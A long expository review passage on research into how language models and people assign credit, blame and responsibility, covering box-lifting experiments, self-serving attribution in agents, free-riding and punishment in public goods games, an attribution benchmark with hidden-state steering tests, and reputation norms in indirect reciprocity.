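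### Three GPT models on the same lifts

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave a written version of the task to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4. Each prompt stated the contestants' strength, effort and force, the weight of the box and the result, then asked for a number from 0 to 10 for one contestant. The researchers averaged the possible answers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gave a 40% probability to 5 and 60% to 10, its answer counted as 8.

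When both contestants produced the same force, all three models gave them similar blame or credit, so they would treat Ann and Ben roughly alike. When both tried equally hard, the models gave the stronger contestant more credit and the weaker one more blame. People don't blame someone for being weak if that person tried as hard as their partner.

Across failures and successes combined, the force formula described all three models best. Its correlation with the models' answers about responsibility was 0.35 after failures and 0.80 after successes for GPT-4o-mini, 0.70 and 0.58 for GPT-4o, and 0.71 and 0.82 for GPT-4. The next table shows how the models' answers correlated with people's.

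| Model | Blame after failures | Credit after successes | Bonus after failures | Bonus after successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 comes close to people when it gives credit, but none of the three models does when it gives blame. Failure itself doesn't fully explain the gap, because after the same failed lifts, GPT-4o's correlation with people is 0.20 for blame and 0.70 for bonuses. The force formula fits GPT-4o about equally well in both cases (0.70 and 0.76), so the model seems to answer both questions in much the same way. People base bonuses on effort, which tends to rise with force, but their blame also depends on what each contestant could have done.

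GPT-4o-mini seems to have a different problem, which its credit ratings alone would not reveal. The force formula fits its bonuses after failures well (0.73) but its blame poorly (0.35). When two equally strong contestants failed, the model blamed them equally, although one had tried harder and lifted more.

### Why models look more human after a success

In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025) extended the responsibility test to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The table gives the correlation of each model's answers with the force formula and with the ensemble formula, which best describes people's answers.

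| Model | Failures: force | Failures: ensemble | Successes: force | Successes: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
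| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

After successes, every model's answers correlate well with both formulas. After failures, no model's answers have a correlation above 0.43 with the ensemble formula. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at working out whether more effort would have turned a failure into a success than whether less effort would have turned a success into a failure.

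The formulas themselves suggest a simpler explanation. Apart from rounding effort to whole percentages, a contestant's probability of changing the result comes to

*P* = 1 − shortfall / unused strength (after a failure)

*P* = 1 − surplus / force (after a success)

or to zero if this is negative. The shortfall is how much more force the pair needed, and the surplus is how much more they produced than they needed. After a failure, *P* depends on strength that the contestant did not use, which can't be read off from force. After a success, it depends only on the forces and the weight of the box.

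If the box weighs 5 instead of 8 and Ann and Ben lift exactly as before, they succeed with a surplus of 1. Because each produces a force of 3, each has a *P* of about 0.67. The formula with both counterfactuals gives them equal credit, as the force formula does, although Ann barely tries. In any successful lift, this formula gives the partner who produced more force at least as much credit as the other. A model that assigned credit and blame by force alone would therefore seem to reason counterfactually about successful lifts but not about failed ones.

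In the published results, GPT-4's answers correlate with the formula for both counterfactuals at 0.80 after successes but only 0.10 after failures. Their correlation with force falls much less, from 0.82 to 0.71. A high score on successes is therefore only weak evidence that a model assigns credit for the same reasons people do. When two successful contestants produced the same force, people still gave more credit to the one who tried harder, but the three GPT models didn't.

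GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B need another explanation, because their blame ratings correlate negatively with the force formula. Both tended to give more blame to whichever contestant had lifted more. They also gave that contestant more credit after successes, so they may have rated how much each person contributed, whether the question was about credit or blame. Alternatively, models may attribute failures to bad luck. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that models tend to attribute other people's successes to effort or ability and their failures to external causes. A model that attributes a failure to the weight of the box has little reason to distinguish between Ann and Ben, though this wouldn't explain why it would give more blame to the one who lifted more.

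Larger models did better on failures. In the Llama 3.1 family, the correlation with the ensemble formula rose from −0.29 for the smallest model to 0.25 for the middle one and 0.38 for the largest. But the largest model's judgments correlated more strongly with force, at 0.62. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

It isn't clear why these models rely on force. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues suggest that internet text may emphasise results over effort, that the models may be poor at counterfactual reasoning, or that they may fail to recognise its relevance. Asking a model directly whether Ann could have saved the lift would help distinguish these explanations. If it says yes and still blames her no more than Ben, it can do the reasoning but doesn't use it. The models also had to give a number straight away, which may have made the task harder. Gandhi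 and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning brought models' judgements of emotion closer to people's, and it might help here too.

### Outcomes the model helped to produce

The observers who judge Ann and Ben have no stake in the outcome, but people who do often claim more credit when things go well than blame when they go badly. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 800 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game in an earlier study.

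In the game, two partners look for food along a line of nine locations with a predator at the far end. The reward rises from 1 point at location 1 to 4 at location 2 and eventually 81 at location 9, and the risk of an attack rises too. Each partner privately chooses a location, and both end up at the midpoint between their choices, where they share either the reward or a loss. After each of 60 rounds, each partner rates their own share of the credit or blame from 0 (none) to 1 (all), in steps of 0.25. To make the agents differ, the researchers gave each one of three short descriptions of its attitude to risk.

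On average, the share of credit people claimed was 0.081 higher than the share of blame they accepted, while for agents the difference was 0.031. If two partners agreed about who was responsible, their shares would add up to 1 after both wins and losses, and the average difference would be zero. Instead, two people's shares added up to about 0.16 more after wins than after losses, and two agents' shares added up to about 0.06 more.

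Agents therefore seem less self-serving than people, but they also used much less of the scale, answering 0.5 in 74% of rounds and never giving 1. The agents' bias is smaller in absolute terms but almost as consistent as people's. Okada and colleagues divided the average difference by how much it varied between respondents and got 0.48 for people and 0.43 for agents.

It also comes from a different partner. The table shows the share of credit or blame that the more cautious partner and the bolder partner each took.

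| Partner in that round | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Bolder | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Among people, most of the bias comes from cautious partners, who take almost half the credit but less than a third of the blame. They have some grounds for claiming credit, because a cautious choice also contributes to a win by making an attack less likely. Among the models, the bolder agents accept less blame than they claim credit, while the cautious agents treat the two almost the same.

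The descriptions may have contributed to this. Every prompt for an agent with the boldest profile, including the question about blame, began with a statement that the agent generally sees risk-taking as worthwhile and feels able to handle it. Such an agent might well accept less blame for a bold choice that went wrong. Okada and colleagues also ran 100 agents without any description. A simple check would be to compare how the bolder and the more cautious of those agents divide blame.

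People and agents also responded differently to how much bolder one partner was than the other. For each location that people moved ahead of their partner, their share of the credit rose by 0.042 after a win and their share of the blame rose by 0.066 after a loss. For agents, the increases were 0.049 after a win and 0.036 after a loss. A person three locations ahead of their partner would therefore take about 0.20 more of the blame than if both had chosen the same location, while an agent would take about 0.11 more. Agents were again close to people after a success and further from them after a failure. The overlap between the box-lifting formulas can't explain the difference here, so Llama 3.3 70B may handle some aspect of blame differently from people.

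Okada and colleagues also asked whether these judgements were related to compromise. They used each player's choices to estimate how much weight that player gave to the partner's preferred location. People who gave it more weight tended to show less self-serving bias, with a correlation of −0.25. The correlation for agents was −0.15, but it weakened to −0.04 once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners were, and could no longer be distinguished from zero.

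The paper calls the agents' attributions "decoupled from compromise". This describes the agents fairly, but it is less certain that people differ from them. The human correlation is also weak, and after the same adjustment it falls to −0.13 and does not differ significantly from the agents' correlation. However, a regression that included both partners' weights did find a weaker relationship in agents. An agent that accepts its share of the blame for a loss may still not accommodate its partner in the next round.

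### Blaming a free-rider

Ann looks a lot like a free-rider, someone who shares in a group's benefit while leaving the work to others. *Making better decisions in groups* treats free-riding and "social loafing" as the same problem. In its classic example, which is also physical, people pull less hard on a rope in a group than they do alone, and their effort drops further as the group grows.

A model that judges people by what they produced may blame the wrong person when some had less to give than others. In Split or Steal, John and Bill have the same two options. John contributes everything and Bill nothing, so Bill is the free-rider whether the model judges by output or by effort. The same is true of free-riders in a public goods game in which everyone starts with the same amount. A model that tracked only output could therefore condemn free-riders in these games without considering what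 they could have done.

When people start with different amounts, the person who contributes more may also hold back more. Suppose four people play a public goods game in which each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every member. Ann has 20 tokens and puts in 5. Ben has 5 and puts in 4. A model that compares only the number of tokens contributed will blame Ben more. But Ann gave a quarter of her tokens, while Ben gave four-fifths of his. The 15 tokens Ann kept would also have returned 6 tokens to each of the other players, while the one Ben kept would have returned 0.4. If people judge this as they judge lifting, they will blame Ann more.

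People may judge holding back in the box-lifting task somewhat differently from free-riding, because the task is a collaboration and not a strict dilemma. Effort has no downside in the stories, so Ann gains nothing by holding back, whereas a free-rider keeps the money. People might blame the free-rider more than Ann for profiting from other people's contributions. They might also blame the free-rider less if they think she is entitled to keep her own money, since it is harder to argue that Ann is entitled to hold back effort when lifting a box.

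The two tasks also differ in how contributions affect the result. A box either rises or doesn't, so a little extra effort may decide the outcome or change nothing, whereas every token changes the result in the public goods game. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) propose in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* that people consider both whether someone made a difference to the outcome and how important that person seemed beforehand. *Finding fault* reports three experiments on blame in teams. When a task needed everyone's contribution, people tended to put more blame on a member who failed if more of the others had succeeded. They tended to blame that member less when one member's success could make up for another's failure. A flatmate whose missing rent gets everyone evicted is therefore likely to get more blame if all the others have paid. The box-lifting studies with language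 models used only pairs, so they can't show whether models follow this pattern.

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label players in a three-person public goods game as good or bad. Given only basic information about the game and the players' reputations, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding. The prompts called the two actions "X" and "Y", so the models weren't just reacting to the word "defect". But the study leaves out the comparison that matters most here, because players could pay either a fixed amount, the same for everyone, or nothing, and no people answered the same questions.

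Other studies let models punish each other, which is less direct evidence because the punisher is also a player. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds, with each player receiving 20 tokens per round. After seeing the contributions, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. The 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors, as people usually do. With the 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, players received 0.4 to 0.6 more points of punishment for each extra token they contributed.

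People sometimes punish generous members too, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. Teo found almost no relationship between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, so revenge is unlikely to explain why models do it. Calling the punishment a "fee" or "deduction" made no consistent difference to contributions. The 7-billion-parameter model punished high contributors more across all rounds but low contributors more in the first round, which is poor evidence for any settled view about who deserves punishment.

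Frequent punishment is also not good evidence that models are strict with free-riders. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), models bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs of a public goods game, though two Qwen3 models never bought any. The option to punish raises contributions in experiments with people, but in this study final contributions fell in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible. The models that spent most on punishment tended to show the largest falls.

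A better test would ask both people and models to judge Ann and Ben, who start with unequal numbers of tokens, as onlookers with nothing at stake. The researcher could hold each contribution fixed and vary only the starting amounts. A model that judges only by the amount contributed will blame Ann equally whether she put in 5 of 5 tokens or 5 of 20. To check that the model hasn't overlooked the starting amounts, the researcher should also ask it how many tokens Ann kept.

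## How intention, knowledge and duty affect the blame models assign

Strength and money limit what a person could have contributed. Onlookers deciding how much to blame someone usually also consider whether the person acted on purpose, what they knew at the time, and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm.

Suppose Rosa and Karl farm on either side of a shared well. In a dry summer, each gains by watering at night, whatever the other does, but if both do it, the well runs dry and both lose more than they gained. They agree to stop watering once the water falls below a red mark. One morning the water is far below the mark, Rosa's field is wet, and Karl has no water for his. He will want to blame Rosa, but how much she deserves depends on how it happened.

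### The steps from a bad outcome to blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, an October 2026 study of 32 models by Zhaoxin Yu and colleagues, draws on three theories of how people assign blame. In Bernard Weiner's theory of responsibility, an onlooker asks whether a person or the situation caused the outcome, whether the person could have controlled it, and whether any circumstances count in their favour. Kelly Shaver's theory extends to blame. An onlooker who finds that a person caused the harm asks whether that person foresaw it, intended it and acted freely, then weighs any justification or excuse.

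In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose that the later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones:

1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, an onlooker may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
3. Did they bring it about intentionally?
4. If they did, what were their reasons, and do those reasons justify it?
5. If they did not, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

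Applied to the well, the steps give different results for four versions of the story.

| Version | What Rosa did | What decides the blame | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | turned on the pump to get a bigger harvest | whether her reason justifies it | high |
| Coerced | turned it on because her landlord threatened to evict her | whether her reason justifies it | lower |
| Ignorant | turned it on because a faulty gauge showed plenty of water | whether she should and could have checked | low, unless checking was easy |
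| Failed attempt to cooperate | switched it off, but a broken switch left it running | whether she should and could have noticed | little or none |

"Intention" can refer to the act or to the violation. In the ignorant version, Rosa turned on the pump on purpose but did not break the agreement on purpose. Malle and colleagues' third question is about intending the violation. Yu and colleagues use "intention" for the act, so they would say that the ignorant Rosa acted intentionally but lacked foreknowledge.

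People may not take these steps in order. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, Spellman argues that people may move back and forth between the steps repeatedly, while also imagining how things could have gone differently. Someone who already dislikes Rosa might decide that she should have tested the switch, and then blame her for not testing it. People also sometimes blame the person who was harmed. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that such cases may be exceptions to standard theories of blame.

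People expect anyone who assigns blame to give grounds for it. Malle and colleagues point out that it is acceptable to call something wrong without being able to explain why, but not to say that a person deserves blame without being able to explain why. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities set standards of evidence for blame because it can harm the critic, the transgressor and the community. If Karl blames Rosa in front of the neighbours and the switch turns out to be broken, he will owe her an apology.

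### Blame for a bad result

Suppose Rosa deliberately drains the well, but heavy rain refills it before Karl wakes up. She has done the same thing as in the deliberate version, but Karl has lost nothing. Most people would probably blame her less, although they might find what she did just as wrong.

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested this with eight short stories, varying separately whether a person believed an action would cause harm, whether they wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the partner either burns a hand or happens to let go in time. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the action was, and another 160 rated how much blame the person deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in each judgement the three factors explained.

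| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What the person believed would happen | 62% | 50% |
| What the person wanted to happen | 21% | 13% |
| What actually happened | 3% | 22% |

Belief mattered most for judgements of both blame and wrongness, but the result mattered far more for blame. How much each factor mattered depends on the stories, and a death might have more effect than a burnt hand. The three factors also contributed almost independently. People did not require both a bad intention and a bad result before blaming someone, and they assigned slight blame even for harm that the person had neither wanted nor expected.

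Cushman also found that people are more lenient towards a failed attempt when the harm happens anyway by other means. If Rosa's pump breaks before she can drain the well, and an earthquake then empties it, people should blame her less than if the well had stayed full. Cushman proposes that people judge such cases using two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the person was thinking. Presumably the first process leads them to attribute the harm to the earthquake, so they blame Rosa less. This effect would make a good test for language models, because a model that had learned only the common-sense rule that worse intentions and worse results deserve more blame would not show it.

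Kupfer et al. describe research by Kneer and Machery that found two reasons why results affect people's judgments even when, like Rosa with the rain, the person could not control them. When harm is severe, people infer that whoever caused it was more careless. People also impose a harsher penalty, even after the researchers account for how careless they think the person was. The inference about carelessness is sometimes reasonable, since careless people do cause more serious accidents, but it can also come from hindsight, because an outcome seems more predictable once it has happened.

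### Luck in models' judgements

Language models seem to be affected by hindsight too. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki's summary in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), hindsight affected the models much more than it affected people. *MoCa* (2023) tested models on stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but models still weighted the factors that affect causal and moral judgements quite differently from people. The models in both studies are now old.

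Nakayashiki's own experiment tested eleven recent models on choices rather than blame. Each task involved two tools that cost the same. One had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. A model read about a run that had used the better tool but failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

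After reading the lesson from the failure, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs. They did so in only 0.4% of runs if they read about the same failure with an irrelevant note in place of the lesson. So knowing about the bad luck had almost no effect by itself. It mattered once a model had turned it into advice, perhaps partly because the instructions for writing a lesson from a failure asked for recovery procedures. The lesson also had a much smaller effect when the record stated that failures were independent of one another. (When the record did not say so, a recent failure might reasonably suggest that the tool had developed a fault.)

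Bad luck affected the next choice made by six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. For the three Claude and two GPT models, any effect was below 10 percentage points. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. A similar instruction might reduce the influence of luck on blame.

### How 32 models assign responsibility and blame

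Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. Every scenario ends badly, so the benchmark can't show whether a better outcome would have reduced the blame. It covers five other factors, which the researchers call attribution dimensions:

- Intention: the person performed the action deliberately.
- Voluntariness: the person acted freely and not under threat, orders or pressure.
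- Foreknowledge: the person knew what could happen, or should have foreseen it.
- Controllability: the person had the practical means to prevent the outcome.
- Obligation: the person had a duty to prevent it.

About 62% of the questions come from scenarios that the researchers wrote by varying these factors in 11 templates. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and leaves the choice to a platoon leader. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of the buildings but picks it anyway, and a soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order. The other questions come from real conflicts that people described on a Reddit forum. Every question has a Chinese and an English version. Each asks how responsible one person is, or how much blame that person deserves, and the answer must be "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

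The best model overall was Grok-4.3, which gave exactly the same answer as the human experts 58.00% of the time, averaged across responsibility and blame and four prompt styles. Its average rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the people in a scenario was 0.627. Among the 23 open models, which range from 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, both measures rose strongly with size. Models of the same size still differed, though. Qwen3-8B matched the experts on 48% of responsibility questions, while Llama 3.1 8B matched them on 38%.

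When someone had caused harm without acting deliberately, Grok-4.3 matched the experts on blame 62% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-5-mini. When the person had acted deliberately, the figures were 59% and 54%. GPT-5-mini also did much worse when the person had not foreseen the harm. This suggests that GPT-5-mini would probably judge Rosa more reliably if she had acted deliberately than if she had tried to switch off the pump. However, the scenarios in each group also differ in other ways, and these figures don't show whether GPT-5-mini was too harsh or too lenient.

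The models also had trouble with duty. In some scenarios, one person is supposed to watch over another, such as a supervisor with an intern or a parent with a child. Always answering "high" would have matched the experts on about 60% of the responsibility questions in this group, but none of the 32 models got above 52%. Every model must therefore have given some of these people less responsibility than the experts did.

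Asking models to reason step by step raised their average exact agreement from 40.5% to 43.1%. Naming the five dimensions and asking models to consider each one raised it to only 41.9%. Knowing the dimensions isn't enough to reproduce the experts' answers. The researchers also wrote a simple rule based on attribution theory and gave it the correct value of every dimension, and it matched the experts on 47% of blame questions. The rule did better than the average language model but clearly worse than Grok-4.3, which had to work everything out from the story.

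### Getting the order right but not the level

Most models matched the experts' exact answers more often for responsibility than for blame, but were better at ranking people by blame. A made-up set of answers about the artillery strike shows how this can happen.

| Person | Responsibility: experts | Responsibility: model | Blame: experts | Blame: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | medium | high | low | no |
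| Platoon leader | high | high | high | medium |
| Soldier | high | high | medium | low |

For responsibility, the model gets two of the three answers exactly right, but it rates everyone the same, so it gets no credit for ranking. For blame, it misses every answer by one level but ranks everyone in the correct order.

Across all 32 models, exact agreement with the experts averaged 43.1% for responsibility and 39.8% for blame, while rank correlation averaged 0.348 for responsibility and 0.400 for blame. Yu and colleagues explain that to choose a level of blame, a model has to judge how serious the conduct was and how much the excuses count, whereas it can often tell who deserves more blame without settling either question. This seems right, but the distribution of the experts' answers also matters. They chose "high" for 43% of responsibility questions and only 32% of blame questions. Going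 by the published counts, a model that always gave the most common answer in each half of the benchmark would match the experts on 42.7% of responsibility questions and 33.7% of blame questions. The average model beats this baseline by only 0.4 percentage points on responsibility but by about 6 on blame, so models do better on blame by both measures once exact agreement is compared with the baseline.

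The experts also spread their blame answers more evenly over the four levels in the written scenarios, the only ones with several people to rank. This probably gave models clearer differences to detect.

Grok-4.3 was an exception to the general pattern. It matched 60.0% of the blame answers and 56.0% of the responsibility answers, and its rank correlation was also higher for blame (0.702) than for responsibility (0.552).

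Some of the disagreement may only be about what the words mean. The experts had written definitions of all four levels. For example, blame is "medium" when mitigating factors reduce it. The models' prompts listed the four words without defining them. A model could share the experts' view of the soldier but call the blame "low" where they call it "medium". That would reduce exact agreement without necessarily affecting the ranking.

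### Whose judgements the benchmark uses

The reference answers come from two social psychologists, who agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues discarded the other 1,161. The remaining questions are probably clearer, so models might match any single expert less often on the full set.

The experts also had instructions to consider whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily, and whether they had violated an obligation. These are largely the same factors as in the theories. Ordinary people without such instructions might pay more attention to how badly things turned out.

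Most of the written scenarios aren't social dilemmas either. They include a food allergy, a drowning, a collision during a driving test and a lost company document. The duties in them mostly come from a role, such as supervising an intern, whereas Rosa's duty comes from an agreement that protects her only if Karl keeps it too. If Karl had drained the well the week before, some people would say she no longer owed him anything. The benchmark doesn't test whether models recognise that kind of excuse.

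### Finding the five factors inside a model

A model could give the same answer as an expert for different reasons, so Yu and colleagues examined whether the five dimensions influence models' answers. They used five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model wrote "high", "medium", "low" or "no". They then took four steps.

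First, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the hidden state whether, for example, the person had acted intentionally. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. For the written scenarios, they tested it on types of event absent from the training data. Guessing would score 50%, and the classifiers for intention and obligation approached 90% in the Llama 8B and Qwen models.

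A classifier's success shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In the second step, the researchers therefore turned the classifier's weights into a direction along which they could change the hidden state. Because the dimensions tend to occur together, they removed the part of the intention weights that they could reconstruct from the weights for the other four dimensions. This left a direction *v* more specific to intention.

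Third, they shifted the hidden state along this direction:

*h*′ = *h* ± 8*v*

Here *h* is the original hidden state, *h*′ is the changed one, and *v* has length 1. Adding 8*v* should make the model treat the action as more intentional, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

Finally, they checked whether the answer changed as theory predicts, with more intention, freedom, knowledge, control or duty leading to more responsibility and blame. If the original answer was "low" or "medium", it had to rise with one shift and fall with the other. To pass, the shifts had to succeed on significantly more than half the questions. They also had to change the answer more than a random shift of the same length did, and more than a shift along a direction learned from scrambled labels.

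Intention and obligation passed the tests most consistently, for both responsibility and blame in all five models at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Foreknowledge affected both judgements in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability passed least often. Across all dimensions, 33 of 50 tests passed at 60% depth, compared with 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the final layer.

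Theory predicts the same effect for all five dimensions, so these results are less specific than they look. When the model is about to write "high", its hidden state presumably contains information about that answer. Experts also tend to answer "high" when someone acted intentionally, so the intention classifier might learn partly to detect an upcoming "high". If so, shifting the hidden state along the classifier's direction would push the model towards "high" even if it changed nothing about intention. Removing what the classifiers have in common should reduce this problem, but may not eliminate it.

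Yu and colleagues also made the shift earlier, at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. This is a better test because the shift comes well before the answer. Some shifts still worked, especially in the Llama models, but the results were much less consistent.

A model can also pass the test and still judge poorly. Llama-3.2-1B passed for both intention and obligation, but it matched the experts on only about 14% of responsibility questions and 16% of blame questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A shift in the "intention" direction can evidently change the model's answers even though it can't tell who deserves the blame.

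### Appraisals inside models that infer emotions

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) had earlier used similar methods to study emotions in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. Their data were short descriptions of emotional events, with ratings of appraisals such as how pleasant the event was and whether another person had caused it. They first found that ten models seem to infer the emotion mostly in their middle layers. They recorded a model's activity in these layers as it read one description, then copied that activity into the same layers as it read another. The model often gave the emotion from the first description.

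They then shifted appraisals inside Llama 3.2 1B. Strengthening the appraisal that another person was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Strengthening the appraisal of pleasantness produced more joy and pride. Because different shifts led to different emotions, the result can't come from a single direction that makes every answer more severe. In this respect it is stronger evidence than the blame experiment.

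It has a similar weakness, however. Descriptions of anger usually involve someone else's wrongdoing, so a direction for "another person caused this" may be partly a direction for anger. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals might only be correlated with the emotions. They also analysed only descriptions for which the model had already given the labelled emotion, and shifted appraisals in only one small model. The paper is also inconsistent about what happened when they combined pleasantness with another person's responsibility. The text reports more pride, while a figure caption reports more joy. The theory predicts joy, because people feel proud of good things they bring about themselves.

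Still, the result contrasts with Yeo and Jaidka's finding that models' anger ratings hardly changed when a vignette specified who was responsible. A model may have an internal connection between responsibility and anger that researchers can activate directly but a sentence in a story activates only weakly. This is only a possibility, since the two studies used different models, and running both tests on the same model would help test it.

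### Responsibility that doesn't affect the decision

Even a model that judges responsibility as people do may not act on that judgment. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations and a group of people decided whether a kidney should go to a patient who had never engaged in a harmful behaviour or to one who had but had since stopped. People left the decision to chance about a third of the time, while most configurations did so in nearly every response. Llama-4-Scout almost always chose the patient who had never engaged in the behaviour.

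The models that left the choice to chance considered the patient's responsibility in their written reasoning and decided that it should not determine who got the kidney. The more capable models did this more often. Many doctors would probably agree with that decision. A model might likewise hold Rosa fully responsible for draining the well and still divide the remaining water equally between her and Karl.

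## When models call a person good or bad for refusing to help

Ana and Ben work in the same restaurant. Ben asks Ana to take his night shift so he can watch a football match. Ana has nothing planned, but she says no. Ben rarely covers for anyone, even when he is free, and all the staff know it. Did Ana do something bad?

The helper gives up an evening to cover a shift, and we assume the colleague gains more than the helper loses, so this is a donation game. Ana clearly refused knowingly and on purpose. An onlooker still has to decide whether Ben's behaviour towards other people justifies her refusal.

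### Four rules for judging a refusal

In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, rather than those who have helped them directly. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes an experiment in which eighty Swiss students, in groups of ten, could each pay 2 francs to give another student 4. They played under pseudonyms, knew that the other student could not repay them, and saw whether that student had given money to others. In seven of the eight groups, the students who received money had a better record of giving, on average, than those who received nothing.

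Indirect reciprocity needs a rule for deciding who gets a good reputation, which researchers call a social norm. An observer who knows what the donor did and what reputation the recipient had can face four cases. Researchers therefore write a norm as four probabilities of a good verdict:

*d* = (*d*(G,C), *d*(G,D), *d*(B,C), *d*(B,D))

G or B is the recipient's reputation (good or bad), and C or D is the donor's choice (cooperate or defect). Ana defected against someone with a bad reputation, so the last number applies to her. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes the following four norms as the most common in research on the subject.

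| Norm | Probabilities | Ana refuses Ben | Ana helps Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | (1, 0, 1, 0) | bad | good |
| Simple Standing | (1, 0, 1, 1) | good | good |
| Shunning | (1, 0, 0, 0) | bad | bad |
| Stern Judging | (1, 0, 0, 1) | good | bad |

Under all four norms, helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. The norms differ only when the recipient is bad, as in Ana's case. Image Score ignores the recipient's reputation, so Ana is bad because she refused. Under Simple Standing she is good whether she helps or refuses, and under Shunning she is bad either way. Under Stern Judging she is good because she refused, and she would have been bad if she had helped.

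### What 21 models said about refusals like Ana's

Pires and colleagues tested models on 43,200 prompts about cases like this. They formed 240 ordered pairs of people from sixteen names and combined these with two actions, two reputations, nine contexts and five phrasings. In each prompt, they told the model that it had previously thought the recipient good or bad, described the donor helping or not helping, and asked for a one-word opinion of the donor, "good" or "bad". They ran every model at temperature zero and averaged its verdicts for each of the four combinations of action and reputation.

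The table shows ten of the 21 models. The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the published figures for all 21.

| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Phi-4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
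| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Grok 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

When the recipient is good, nearly all the models agree, except Llama 2 7B, which approves of almost everyone. When the recipient is bad, 15 of the 21 models still approve of helping more than 95% of the time, but the models disagree about refusing. Of the 21, 10 call a person in Ana's position good more often than bad, and 11 call that person bad more often.

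Most models fall between Image Score and Simple Standing. Llama 3.3 70B is the only one close to Stern Judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B lie between Image Score and Shunning, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro match none of the four norms consistently.

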